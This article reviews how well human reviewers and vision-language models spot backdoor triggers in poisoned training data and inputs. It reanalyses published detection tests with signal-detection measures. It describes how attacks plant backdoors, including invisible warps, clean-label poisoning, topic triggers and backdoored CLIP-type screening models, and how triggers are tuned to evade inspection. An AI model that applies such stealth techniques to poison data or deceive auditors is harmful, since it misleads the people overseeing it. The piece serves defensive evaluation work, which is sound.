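# How well people and vision-language models detect backdoor triggers in poisoned inputs

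## What is a backdoor trigger, and who might notice one?

A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned by a machine-learning model, that changes the model's output whenever the input contains a chosen mark, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker on a photographed object, a slight distortion of a whole picture, a phrase, or even the subject of a text. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects, so the usual check on a new model, its accuracy on clean examples, doesn't reveal the backdoor. In most of the attacks that researchers have studied, the attacker plants the backdoor by tampering with a small part of the training data. A person or a second model that inspects the data therefore has some chance of noticing the tampering.

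### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They trained an image classifier to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart, using a public collection of 8,612 photographs of American road signs. They added copies of stop-sign pictures to the training set, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. The classifier then classified 90.3 per cent of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The figure was 94.2 per cent with a small picture of a bomb in place of the square, and 93.7 per cent with a flower.

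On clean pictures, the three tampered classifiers averaged 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.0 for an untampered one, so an owner who checked only the average would probably have accepted all three. A class-by-class check might have raised suspicion about the bomb version, whose accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, but this result comes from one photograph of one sign.

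The doctored pictures in the training set are poisoned samples: training examples that an attacker has altered to plant a backdoor or some other unwanted behaviour. The photograph of the sign with the Post-it is a triggered input, meaning an input to the finished model that carries the trigger. And the 90.3 per cent is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model does what the attacker wants. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it a little more tightly for classifiers:

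$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

Here x is a clean image with true label y, T(x) is the same image with the trigger on it, and f is the model. The condition on the right excludes images that already belong to the target class. Without it, a classifier that labeled every image correctly would still be counted as fooled on a tenth of the images in a test set with ten equally common classes.

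Gu and colleagues do not say how many sign pictures they altered, but an attack can work with very few. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) added a patch trigger to about 150 pictures, or 0.3 per cent, of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs. The attack success rate was 100 per cent. Poisoning the same share of Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, gave a success rate of 86.7 per cent. A reviewer who draws pictures at random from the poisoned CIFAR-10 set would see a poisoned one about once in every 333.

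### The label as a clue

Anyone who looks at a relabelled sample's picture and label together can see the mistake, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) and *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022), which both propose attacks of their own, criticise the older method for this. Turner and colleagues tested it by hiding 100 poisoned images among 50,000. They used a small classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images to rank the set by how badly each label fitted its picture, then looked through the top of the list. The first 300 images held about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas 300 random images would hold fewer than one on average. The researchers inspected the images themselves and knew what they had hidden.

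In clean-label poisoning, the altered example keeps its correct label, so checking labels doesn't reveal it. This attack is harder to carry out, because a model that can already recognise a bird by its shape tends to learn little from a square in the corner. When Turner and colleagues put the standard trigger only on correctly labelled images, the attack success rate passed 50 per cent for just one class, even with a quarter of the images poisoned. The attack worked when the birds were also altered slightly, enough to mislead a classifier while a person still saw a bird.

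Keeping the correct label on a poisoned image has drawbacks for the attacker, including a more visible change to the image. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks using computed measures of image change and found that these "clean-label" attacks tended to alter the image more than most. A reviewer of such data would therefore need to look for strange images, because the labels will be correct.

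Authors do not always keep to the definition. Wahida, Chamikara and colleagues (2025) write in *From Detection to Correction* that they study clean-label attacks on face recognition. But their opening illustration shows one man's face, with subtle make-up, under another man's name, and anyone who knows the two faces would notice that the label is wrong.

### What there is to see

Surveys tend to sort triggers by technique, though a reviewer checking inputs cares more about what is visible. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists patches, blended patterns, semantic triggers (natural attributes such as glasses) and transformations of the whole input. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the first two categories and adds "dynamic" triggers, which vary with the image.

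A pasted patch is the easiest trigger to notice. The classic example is a tiny black-and-white pattern in a corner of the picture, which Turner and colleagues call clearly visible and unnatural. It has hard edges, has no apparent reason to be there, and appears in the same place in many training images. Newer patches are harder to notice. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes patches whose colour and texture follow the background, because fixed colours produce "conspicuous visual anomalies". Even a conspicuous patch can look normal in context, since real stop signs sometimes have stickers on them.

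A faint overlay spreads noise or a second image thinly over the whole picture. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes the effect as smooth and of low salience. A viewer might notice a haze or a ghostly texture, most likely in areas that should be plain, such as sky. Measured across all pixels, the overlay still changes the image more than the patch does, because it slightly alters nearly every pixel, while the patch makes large changes to only a few. Tajalli and colleagues report PSNR, a similarity score in decibels on which a higher number means a closer match to the original. On CIFAR-10, the patch scored 25.8 and the overlay 21.0.

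A slight warp shifts what is already in the picture without adding a foreign object for people to find. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, argued that people are good at spotting an incongruous part of an image and bad at spotting small changes in geometry. In their test on traffic signs, volunteers missed the warp far more often than patches or overlays. When they did notice it, it was because they knew what shape the sign should be. One round sign was not entirely round, and another sign had a slightly curved right edge.

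Colour changes across the whole picture can be fainter still. BppAttack, which reduces the number of shades in an image, scored 40.5 decibels on CIFAR-10, the closest match to the original among the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured. A viewer might at best notice some banding where shades should blend smoothly, and may well see nothing without the original alongside.

Some triggers are ordinary objects that anyone can see but that don't look suspicious in a single picture. In face recognition, the trigger can be a hat, a pair of glasses or make-up. *FlowHijack* (2026), which studies models that steer robots from camera images and written instructions, uses a potted plant in the background or a person in a plaid shirt. The evidence is a coincidence across many pictures, such as everyone in the plaid shirt having the same label, or the robot making the same odd movement whenever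 the plant is there. To notice it, someone would have to think to look for that coincidence among all the others in a large collection.

In text, the crudest triggers are special characters, words or phrases that a reader may notice because they do not belong. *Under-confidence Backdoors* also mentions triggers that consist of a particular grammatical pattern. Each sentence that follows the pattern may pass as ordinary prose, and at most, someone who reads many of them might sense that they share a structure.

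Image captions raise a similar issue, except that the trigger is in the picture and the suspicious text is the label. Several of the attacks in *BadCLIP++* replace the caption of every poisoned image with "A photo of banana". A reviewer can notice that the caption doesn't match the picture or that it is repeated across images. One variant rotates through phrases such as "a ripe banana" and "a banana on a plate", which makes the repetition less obvious, but the captions still don't match the pictures.

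A trigger is hardest to notice when it is a topic, such as any question about a particular company. The attacker doesn't need to add any words, so nothing in the question looks out of place. A reviewer could notice only that the answers change in character whenever the company comes up, and a single question and answer will rarely show this.

### Before training and in use

Someone can inspect inputs for triggers before training or once the model is in use. Before training, a reviewer has many samples, each with its label or caption, and can in principle find wrong labels, repeated marks and odd coincidences, though the number of samples makes this difficult. Once the model is in use, a reviewer or a screening model sees one input, with no label and nothing to compare it with. They can judge only whether the input looks odd, which may be enough to catch a foreign patch but is almost hopeless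 for a plaid shirt used as a trigger.

Some attacks give the model's owner no chance to notice a trigger in the training data. In the scenarios of Gu and colleagues and of Nguyen and Tran, the attacker trains the model and then hands it over, so the owner never sees a poisoned sample. DFBA, one of the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured, alters the model directly and uses no poisoned samples.

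The trigger can also look quite different during training and during the attack. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) made poisoned images that carry correct labels, show no patch and look like ordinary members of their class. The patch first appears when the attacker uses it on the finished model. In their main setting, they added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class and trained a classifier to separate two classes. A coloured patch covering less than 2 per cent of a picture could then cut the classifier's accuracy from 98 to 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

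Saha and colleagues judge the poisoned images "almost impossible to detect by manual inspection", but they did not try to hide the patch when the trigger is used. They reasoned that by then the attacker cares more about applying the trigger easily than about who sees it. Turner and colleagues take a milder version of this approach, with a trigger that is faint in the training images and fully visible afterwards.

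Measurements also show such gaps. For an adaptive patch attack on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues found a PSNR of 28.7 decibels in the training images and 18.2 in use. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack, the figures were 24.2 and 14.9. A drop of ten decibels means the squared pixel error is ten times larger. Nguyen and Tran, however, applied the same warp in training and in use. Unless an attack keeps its trigger constant in this way, people's failure to notice it in training data is little evidence that a moderator would miss it in a live upload.

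Scanning a trained model's weights for a backdoor is a different task, because nobody has to look at an input. Tajalli and colleagues found that attacks that leave faint traces in the image often leave strong ones inside the model.

### Two kinds of model as reviewer

The reviewer may be a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input. Some VLMs answer in text and others score how well the image and text match, so they review inputs rather differently.

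A chat model receives a picture and a question, such as whether anything in the picture looks added or out of place, and replies in words. It can name what it found, so a person can check. But the reply depends on how the question is worded, and a reply to a question about stickers may not mention make-up.

A matching model takes no questions. In CLIP, the best-known example, one component turns an image into a list of numbers and another turns a text into a list of the same length. Training has brought the lists of matching pairs close together, so that their closeness can serve as a score. Wahida and colleagues write it as

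$$\text{Sim}(x, q) = \langle f_{\text{img}}(x),\, f_{\text{text}}(q) \rangle$$

for an image x and a text q. Someone has to supply the text and decide how low a score counts as suspicious. Before training the obvious text is the label or caption itself, and a stop sign with the label "speed-limit sign" ought to score badly. A clean-label sample ought to score well, which is exactly the trouble with it. In use there is no label to compare, and a text that describes the trigger presupposes that the reviewer knows what to look for.

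Wahida and colleagues use five VLMs to check each face image before training and each face presented to the finished system. The models vote, and a majority is enough to flag an image. Such reviewers have their own training data, which could also be poisoned. *BadCLIP++* describes how to plant backdoors in CLIP-type models using captions like the banana ones, so an auditor who screens a dataset with a downloaded model of this type is trusting that it has no backdoor.

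## How is the detection of triggers measured?

A detection test, whether for people or models, needs poisoned items, clean items and a rule for scoring the answers. Most published tests with people take up a few paragraphs of a paper that proposes a new attack, and each research team chooses its own task. Many report the percentage of people fooled. The same figure, such as 40 per cent, can mean that reviewers did well in one test and badly in another, depending on how often a guesser would be wrong and what the researchers told the reviewers beforehand.

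### Four designs

In a yes/no test, the reviewer judges each item in a mixed set of clean and poisoned items separately. Nguyen and Tran tested their image warp this way, after explaining to the reviewers how the attack works and what traces it leaves. If half the items are poisoned, a reviewer who guesses gets half the answers right, however often she flags. But the more items she flags, the fewer poisoned ones she misses. If she flags 10 per cent of all items at random, she misses 90 per cent of the poisoned ones, and if she flags 90 per cent, she misses 10 per cent.

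Researchers can give models the same test. Wahida and colleagues also list their five face-checking models' verdicts on unaltered faces, and individual models called some of those faces poisoned. Readers need those errors to distinguish a model that detects triggers from one that tends to call any input poisoned.

In a forced-choice test, the reviewer must pick the poisoned item from a small group. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 groups of five images from each of three datasets, with one poisoned image in every group. They told 20 participants what triggers typically look like. A participant guessing at random would pick the poisoned image 20 per cent of the time.

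Xiang and colleagues write that they follow the protocol of Nguyen and Tran, but they changed the task, so the "fooling rate" that both papers report measures different things. For Nguyen and Tran it is the share of wrong yes/no answers, and for Xiang and colleagues it is the share of groups in which the participant chose the wrong image. Xiang and colleagues' rate of about 80 per cent therefore means that participants did no better than guessing, whereas 80 per cent wrong answers in a balanced yes/no test would mean that they did far worse than guessing.

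Forced choice also works with text. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes a test with 34 participants, 18 of them graduate students in computer science. Each participant saw one group of five texts for each of four backdoors and had to choose the suspect text by its naturalness alone. The test therefore measures only whether the triggered text seems less natural than the clean ones. If it seems more natural, a careful participant will choose a clean text, and the score can fall below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

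With only two items in a group, the chance of guessing correctly rises to 50 per cent. *Megatron* (2024), on a clean-label attack against image classifiers, describes such a test. Volunteers saw a clean image and its poisoned version in shuffled positions and chose the one they thought was malicious. In a separate task, with the poisoned version always on the right, they rated the similarity of the two from 1 to 5. This rating has no chance level because no answer is wrong. It measures how close the altered image is to the original, which an auditor rarely has.

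An accept/reject test is closer to ordinary data curation. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) concerns poisoned images that train an image generator to add a particular logo to its pictures without any trigger. Participants reviewed 25 images with the logo and 25 originals, and decided whether each was suitable for training. They also answered questions on things like image quality, and the researchers counted an image as detected if the participant marked it "manipulated". Rejection alone doesn't show that someone noticed the manipulation, since they may reject a poisoned image because it is blurry.

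Accept/reject tests have no fixed chance level, so the rejection rate for poisoned images has to be compared with the rate for the clean originals. A reviewer who rejects a fifth of the poisoned images has detected nothing if she also rejects a fifth of the clean ones. When the researchers gave the same task to GPT-4o, a 2024 vision-language model, it rejected poisoned images about as often as it wrongly rejected clean ones.

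In a search test, the reviewer looks for one or a few poisoned items among many clean ones. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes an attack on text classifiers in which the poisoned sentences don't contain the trigger, and it includes a small search test. Six doctoral students in machine learning each looked through 99 clean sentences and one poisoned one, all presented as coming from SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. They had read the paper and knew SST-2. The researchers told them that SST-2 naturally contains awkward and odd sentences, but not whether it had been tampered with or how often. The students had unlimited time but no access to the labels, and two of the six found the poisoned sentence.

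The students could flag as many sentences as they liked, so the probability of flagging the poisoned one by chance depends on how many they flagged, which the paper does not give. The probability is 1 per cent for a student who flags one sentence at random and 10 per cent for one who flags ten.

When a search set contains several poisoned items, finding one can make the others easier to find. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) reports interviews with three people who had searched program code for poisoned examples. One noticed a fixed trigger while skimming because it looked familiar. Two agreed that the triggers would be very difficult to find if fewer examples were poisoned.

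### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

Two error rates are enough to describe a reviewer's answers on a mixed set. One concerns only the poisoned items and the other only the clean items:

$$H = \frac{\text{poisoned items flagged}}{\text{all poisoned items}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{clean items flagged}}{\text{all clean items}}$$

The hit rate, H, is the share of poisoned items that a reviewer flags, so 1 − H is the share missed. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of clean items flagged. Neither rate is informative alone, because a reviewer can get a hit rate of 100 per cent by flagging everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing.

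Psychologists combine them with a simple model of how people judge uncertain evidence. Suppose that every item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Clean items vary, and their suspicion levels form a bell curve. Poisoned items form a second curve of the same shape, shifted upwards by however much the trigger shows. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds her threshold. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and the two observed rates are enough to estimate it:

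$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who flags 84 per cent of poisoned items and 16 per cent of clean ones has a d′ of about 2. So does a reviewer who flags 50 per cent of poisoned items and 2.3 per cent of clean ones. The two reviewers distinguish poisoned from clean items equally well, but the second is more cautious about flagging items. A reviewer who flags poisoned and clean items equally often has a d′ of 0.

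The caution has its own measure, the response criterion:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

For the first reviewer c is 0, and for the second it is about 1. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag inputs, and a negative c means the reviewer flags them readily. An instruction such as "flag anything doubtful" should change c but leave d′ roughly the same, whereas a more visible trigger or better eyesight should raise d′.

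The model makes the simplifying assumption that the two curves have the same spread, and analysts cannot check this from a single pair of rates. Also, d′ has no finite value when a reviewer flags all the poisoned items or none of the clean ones, so analysts must adjust these rates slightly before using the formula.

### When few items are poisoned

The obvious summary of a test is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. With π for prevalence, the share of items in the collection that are poisoned, it works out as

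$$\text{accuracy} = \pi H + (1-\pi)(1-F)$$

The two halves of this formula count equally in a balanced test, but in real training data the second counts far more than the first. Tajalli and colleagues planted a working backdoor by poisoning 0.3 per cent of a dataset. A reviewer who flagged nothing in that dataset would be 99.7 per cent accurate. The reviewer with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms would be 84 per cent accurate, even though she would find most of the poisoned images and the other reviewer would find none.

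Precision is the share of flagged items that really are poisoned:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

It also depends on prevalence, and for the same reviewer it would fall from 84 per cent in a balanced test to under 2 per cent in that dataset. The hit and false-alarm rates do not contain π, so they are better figures to apply from a test to a new setting. They may still shift, because someone who has seen 500 clean images in a row may well become slower to flag the next one.

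*SteganoBackdoor* draws no conclusions from its search test, partly because the test had few students and a high proportion of poisoned sentences. The paper argues that a realistic test would mix all the poisoned sentences that survive automated filters into the full training set of more than 67,000 sentences and ask annotators to clean it. Researchers could then count how many poisoned and clean sentences the annotators flagged and how many they passed. With 50 poisoned sentences, the number used in some of the paper's experiments, about one sentence in 1,340 would be poisoned, compared with one in 100 in the students' search.

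### From a forced choice to d′

A forced choice removes the threshold, because the reviewer must pick something. In the model she picks whichever item arouses the most suspicion, and she is right when the poisoned item beats all the clean ones. For a group of m items with one poisoned, the probability of this is

$$P_{\text{correct}} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ is the area beneath it up to a given point. The first factor is the chance that the poisoned item has suspicion level x, and the second is the chance that all m − 1 clean items stay below it. For a pair, the integral reduces to Φ(d′/√2). The table gives the expected percentage of correct answers for several values of d′. The yes/no column assumes equal numbers of poisoned and clean items and a reviewer with no bias toward either answer.

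| d′ | Yes/no | One of two | One of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 64 | 33 |
| 1 | 69 | 76 | 49 |
| 2 | 84 | 92 | 79 |
| 3 | 93 | 98 | 95 |

A score of 49 per cent therefore means no sensitivity to the trigger in a yes/no test, but moderate sensitivity in a test where participants pick one image from five. The conversion also works in reverse, so a reader who knows only that participants picked the right image from five a third of the time can infer a d′ of about 0.5.

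Forced-choice tests don't measure false alarms. Participants know that exactly one item in each group is poisoned, unlike people reviewing real data, and never have to decide whether they are suspicious enough to discard an image. Researchers can use these tests to find out whether a trigger is visible at all, but they need a yes/no or accept/reject test to predict how many clean images auditors would discard.

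### The traffic-sign test

Nguyen and Tran drew 25 images at random from GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. For each of five triggers, they altered copies of all 25 and mixed them with the originals to make a set of 50. They then asked 40 people, who had first learned about the attack's mechanism and characteristics, whether each image was genuine, and collected 2,000 answers per trigger.

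The triggers were a pasted patch, a second image blended faintly into the first, wavy stripes, a fake window reflection, and an image warp that Nguyen and Tran devised. The first three columns of numbers below are the percentages of wrong answers they report. d′ and c are calculated from these percentages with the formulas above.

| Trigger | Altered images missed | Clean images flagged | All images | d′ | c |
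|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 0.09 |
| Blended image | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 3.5 | −0.46 |
| Stripes | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| Reflection | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 | 3.1 | −0.44 |
| Warp | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 0.32 |

For the warp, the reviewers missed 38.6 per cent of altered images, so their hit rate is 61.4 per cent. Since z(0.614) is 0.29 and z(0.174) is −0.94, d′ is 1.23. For the patch, z(0.913) is 1.36 and z(0.061) is −1.55, so d′ is 2.91.

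Nguyen and Tran describe the 38.6 per cent as "not far away" from the 50 per cent expected from random selection. They are right that the warp was much harder to see than the other triggers. People briefed on what to look for still missed more than a third of the warped signs, and people without the briefing would probably have missed more.

But the comparison leaves out the clean images. Someone tossing a coin would flag half of the clean signs as well as half of the warped ones. The reviewers flagged 17.4 per cent of the clean signs and were about three and a half times as likely to flag a warped one. Fifty per cent is also the wrong benchmark for their misses. They flagged 39.4 per cent of all the images in the warp set, and someone who flagged that many at random would miss 60.6 per cent of the warped signs. The fairest simple comparison uses the error rate for all images, which was 28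 per cent for the reviewers and would be 50 per cent for random guessing on a balanced set, however many images the guesser flagged.

Reviewers with a d′ of 1.23 would pick the warped image out of a pair about 81 per cent of the time, and out of five about 57 per cent of the time. In the format of Xiang and colleagues, the five-image result would be a fooling rate of 43 per cent, where guessing gives 80 per cent. If asked for the single most suspicious image in a hundred with one warped, the same reviewers would choose correctly about 12 per cent of the time. Their sensitivity is the same in all three tasks, so a low score in a long search doesn't by itself show that the trigger is invisible.

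The false alarm rate also varied between tests, although all five sets contained the same 25 originals. Reviewers wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of these in the stripes test and 17.4 per cent in the warp test. Presumably a person looking for stripes can clear a clean sign quickly, whereas one looking for bent edges will find a few on real signs. Nguyen and Tran expected stealthier triggers to cause more errors on clean images as well, which fits the result for the warp but not those for the older triggers. The reflection and the blended image caused more false alarms than the patch, although reviewers missed the patch more often. The negative values of c show that people flagged more freely in the reflection and blended-image tests.

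The patch and the reflection have almost the same overall error rate, 7.4 and 7.7 per cent, but reviewers made a different mix of errors on each. With the patch, they let through nearly four times as many altered images as with the reflection, but discarded about half as many good ones. The overall rate doesn't show this difference because it combines both kinds of error, and it would change if fewer of the images were altered.

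It probably helped the reviewers that each set contained only one kind of trigger and included the original of every altered sign. An auditor usually has neither advantage. But pooling the answers of 40 people with different thresholds tends to give a lower d′ than averaging their individual values, so 1.23 may slightly understate how well a typical reviewer did. Nguyen and Tran do not report how large the pictures appeared on screen, how long people looked at them, or whether the same 40 people judged all five sets. Picture size could matter a good deal for a warp, as the photographs in the collection range from 32 to 250 pixels across and the classifier used the smallest size.

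### What a sound report needs

A report of a detection test should give separate error rates for poisoned and clean items. Others can reanalyse Nguyen and Tran's test only because they report both. A forced-choice test has a single error rate, which should be reported with the size of the group and the score expected from guessing.

A study should also give the number of reviewers and the number of items, because a few reviewers or a few items can produce many answers. The warp result of 38.6 per cent comes from 1,000 answers about altered images. If these answers were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 36 to 42 per cent. But they concern only 25 signs, and some warped signs were much easier to spot than others. If every reviewer gave the same answer about a given sign, there would be only 25 independent observations, and the interval would run from roughly 20 to 58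 per cent. The correct width is somewhere between these two. Nguyen and Tran give no interval, and a proper one would need to account for both the reviewers and the signs.

Intervals matter even more in small tests. If two of six students find a trigger, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 78 per cent. In the text test of *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, each trigger received 34 answers. Guessing would usually produce 3 to 11 correct answers, or 9 to 32 per cent, so a score of 15 per cent would not be evidence that people find the trigger less often than they would by guessing. Averages can also hide differences between images. *Megatron* reports that volunteers identified about half of the poisoned images less than 48 per cent of the time, which is what guessing would produce, but this does not show whether nearly everyone spotted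 a few of the others.

Studies should report the reviewers' instructions word for word, because learning how an attack works, judging naturalness and checking picture quality set reviewers different tasks. The most useful test would run the same items with and without a briefing to measure how much the briefing helps. Studies should also report the share of poisoned items and whether the reviewers knew it.

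Finally, the report should give the attack success rate of the exact trigger that the reviewers saw, because an attacker can make any trigger invisible by weakening it until the model no longer learns it. When Nguyen and Tran reduced the strength of their warp, the images came closer to the originals and the attack worked less often. The warp did achieve a success rate of 98.8 per cent on traffic signs. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* reports the success rates of two text triggers before and after rewriting them to sound more natural. One rose from 92.6 to 93.9 per cent and the other fell from 82.0 to 79.7 per cent, so the less conspicuous wording had very little effect on the attack's success.

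Xiang and colleagues tuned six earlier attacks to keep their triggers invisible, and trained on small datasets. Those attacks then had average success rates of about 2 to 25 per cent. The team's own trigger succeeded on 98.3 per cent of images from a small version of CIFAR-10 and on 39.9 per cent of images from a collection of car photographs, where participants could also only guess.

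## How often do people find triggers in images, and do similarity scores predict it?

People notice pasted patches about nine times in ten, often miss warped images, and do no better than guessing on some recent triggers. Researchers who propose a new trigger seldom test it on people, and often report a similarity score instead, a measure of the distance between a clean image and its altered version. These scores predict what people notice fairly well when people see the original beside the altered image, but less well when they see only the altered image, as auditors and moderators usually do.

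### A trigger that left people guessing

The best recent evidence that a working trigger can be invisible comes from the five-image test by Xiang and colleagues. They add the trigger while an image generator is producing the picture, and the remaining generation steps smooth over much of what a viewer might have noticed. Someone guessing at random would choose the wrong image 80 per cent of the time. Participants chose the wrong image in 80.78 per cent of the groups from a small version of CIFAR-10, 80.43 per cent of those from ten classes of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and 79.45 per cent of those from a collection of car photographs.

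Xiang and colleagues call their result "statistically indistinguishable from random guessing" but report no statistical test, though the claim holds up. The three rates correspond to 3,231, 3,217 and 3,178 wrong answers out of 4,000, which suggests that all 20 participants judged all 200 groups from each dataset. With that many independent answers, pure guessing would give a rate within about 1.2 percentage points of 80 per cent 95 per cent of the time, and all three rates fall in that range. Answers about the same image tend to resemble each other, but allowing for this only widens the range.

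Participants are also unlikely to have scored at chance just because the test was too small to detect a weak ability. They did best on the cars, where they chose correctly 20.55 per cent of the time. Even if the test yielded only 200 independent answers, which is a pessimistic assumption, their true rate is unlikely to be above 26 per cent. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for Nguyen and Tran's image warp. If one of the 20 participants had found every poisoned image while the others guessed, the average rate of correct choices would have risen to 24 per cent.

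The backdoor also worked, with an attack success rate of 72.4 per cent on the ImageNet pictures. The rate was higher for CIFAR-10 and lower for cars.

Still, the other images in each group matter, and Xiang and colleagues do not say whether the four clean ones also came from the generator. They probably did, since otherwise participants must have been unable to tell generated pictures from photographs. Generated pictures contain odd details of their own, which Xiang and colleagues expect to make triggers harder to identify, so participants may have had many odd details to rule out. The briefing on typical triggers may not have helped much, because there was no patch or overlay to look for.

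### An outside test of twenty attacks

Xiang and colleagues tested their own attack, as most researchers in this field do. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) instead tested 20 attacks from other groups. They could cite only two earlier attack papers that had used human evaluators, WaNet (Nguyen and Tran's paper on the warp) and LIRA (a 2021 attack in which a trained generator produces the trigger).

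The table compares four tests. It leaves out the test in *Silent Branding Attack* because the logos in that attack are not triggers.

| Study | Altered images | Reviewers | Task | Result | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, 2026 | Change made during image generation | 20, briefed | Pick one of five | 19 to 21% right | 20% right |
| *Megatron*, 2024 | Clean-label trigger | Volunteers | Pick one of two | Under 48% right on about half the images | 50% right |
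| Liu and colleagues, 2022 | 20 attacks, some in several versions | Computer-science students, 1,526 questionnaires | Flag altered or suspicious images | 62 to 76% of altered and 5 to 24% of clean images flagged | Equal shares flagged |
| Nguyen and Tran, 2021 | Warp | 40, briefed | Judge each image as genuine or not | 28% wrong | 50% wrong |

Liu and colleagues rebuilt equal numbers of backdoor attacks and evasion attacks, which alter an input to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Counting variants, the attacks made 23 kinds of alteration. The researchers applied each kind to six datasets, five of them made up of tiny pictures, and collected 30,369 answers from students at three institutions.

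Each questionnaire had 20 items. In one version, students saw an altered image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. In another, they first saw three clean images from the same dataset and then judged single images as benign or suspicious. The last version left out the clean examples.

Liu and colleagues originally planned to pay workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In a trial of 200 questionnaires, the workers marked identical pairs and completely different pairs as "different" about equally often, close to half the time, so the researchers gave up on the marketplace. Without these obvious pairs, careless workers could have made every trigger look invisible.

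The next table gives the percentage of images that the students flagged.

| Images | Beside the original | After three clean examples | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All altered images | 75.9 | 62.2 | 67.9 |
| Patches | 92.7 | 89.0 | about 90 |
| Changes to the whole image | 72.9 | about 50 | 53.7 |
| Warp only | 28.5 | 17.8 | 32.6 |
| Clean images | 5.2 | 12.5 | 23.7 |

Students caught more altered images with no reference than after seeing clean examples, but their false-alarm rate also almost doubled. Liu and colleagues take the higher detection rate as evidence against the common view that people who do not know a dataset are easier to fool. But the averages in the table give a d′ of about 2.3 when students saw the original alongside, 1.5 after clean examples and 1.2 with no reference. These values are rough because they pool many attacks and datasets, but they suggest that students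 without examples flagged more images of both kinds and were slightly worse at telling altered images from clean ones.

The warp was much harder to detect here than in the test by its inventors, Nguyen and Tran. After clean examples, students who had to look for anything suspicious flagged 17.8 per cent of warped images and 12.5 per cent of clean ones, for a d′ of only about 0.2. Nguyen and Tran made the warp easier to spot by explaining the attack to their reviewers beforehand, using only traffic signs, whose shapes are familiar, and showing one kind of trigger at a time.

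An independent test of another attack cast doubt on Saha and colleagues' expectation that people would hardly ever spot their poisoned images, which don't show the patch. Liu and colleagues grouped these training images with those from two other backdoor attacks that spread noise over the picture, and between 70 and 80 per cent of answers flagged the group. They describe clean-label poisoning as highly detectable with or without a reference. The inventors' own impression is therefore not reliable evidence, although Liu and colleagues' rebuilt versions on tiny pictures may have been easier to spot than the originals.

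### What people catch and what they miss

People find most patches even without another image for comparison. Students flagged one coloured square in about 99 per cent of cases in all three versions of the questionnaire. The main exception is a very small patch in a large picture. Students flagged squares of four by four pixels less often in ImageNet photographs, where each takes up 0.03 per cent of the image at its usual size, than in CIFAR-10 images, where each takes up 1.6 per cent.

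People tend to miss changes that leave a plausible picture. The clearest example is a colour filter like those in photo-sharing apps. Students who saw the original alongside the filtered picture noticed the filter 98.6 per cent of the time. Without the original, they flagged only 33 to 39 per cent of the filtered pictures, because a photograph with faded or tinted colours still looks ordinary. A warp also leaves a plausible picture, but it is harder to spot because even seeing the original often doesn't help.

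Noise is somewhere in between, and how easily people see it depends heavily on the background. Grain shows up against a blue sky or a white wall and disappears in foliage or a crowd. Students therefore found most alterations in computer-made digits with clean backgrounds, but had more trouble finding noise in ImageNet photographs. They also noticed noise from backdoor attacks more often than noise from evasion attacks. They flagged the evasion noise 62.0 per cent of the time when they saw the image beside the original, and 49.4 per cent when they saw it after clean examples. Liu and colleagues explain that a backdoor works only if the model learns the noise as a feature in its own right, and noise that people miss tends to be too faint for the model to learn.

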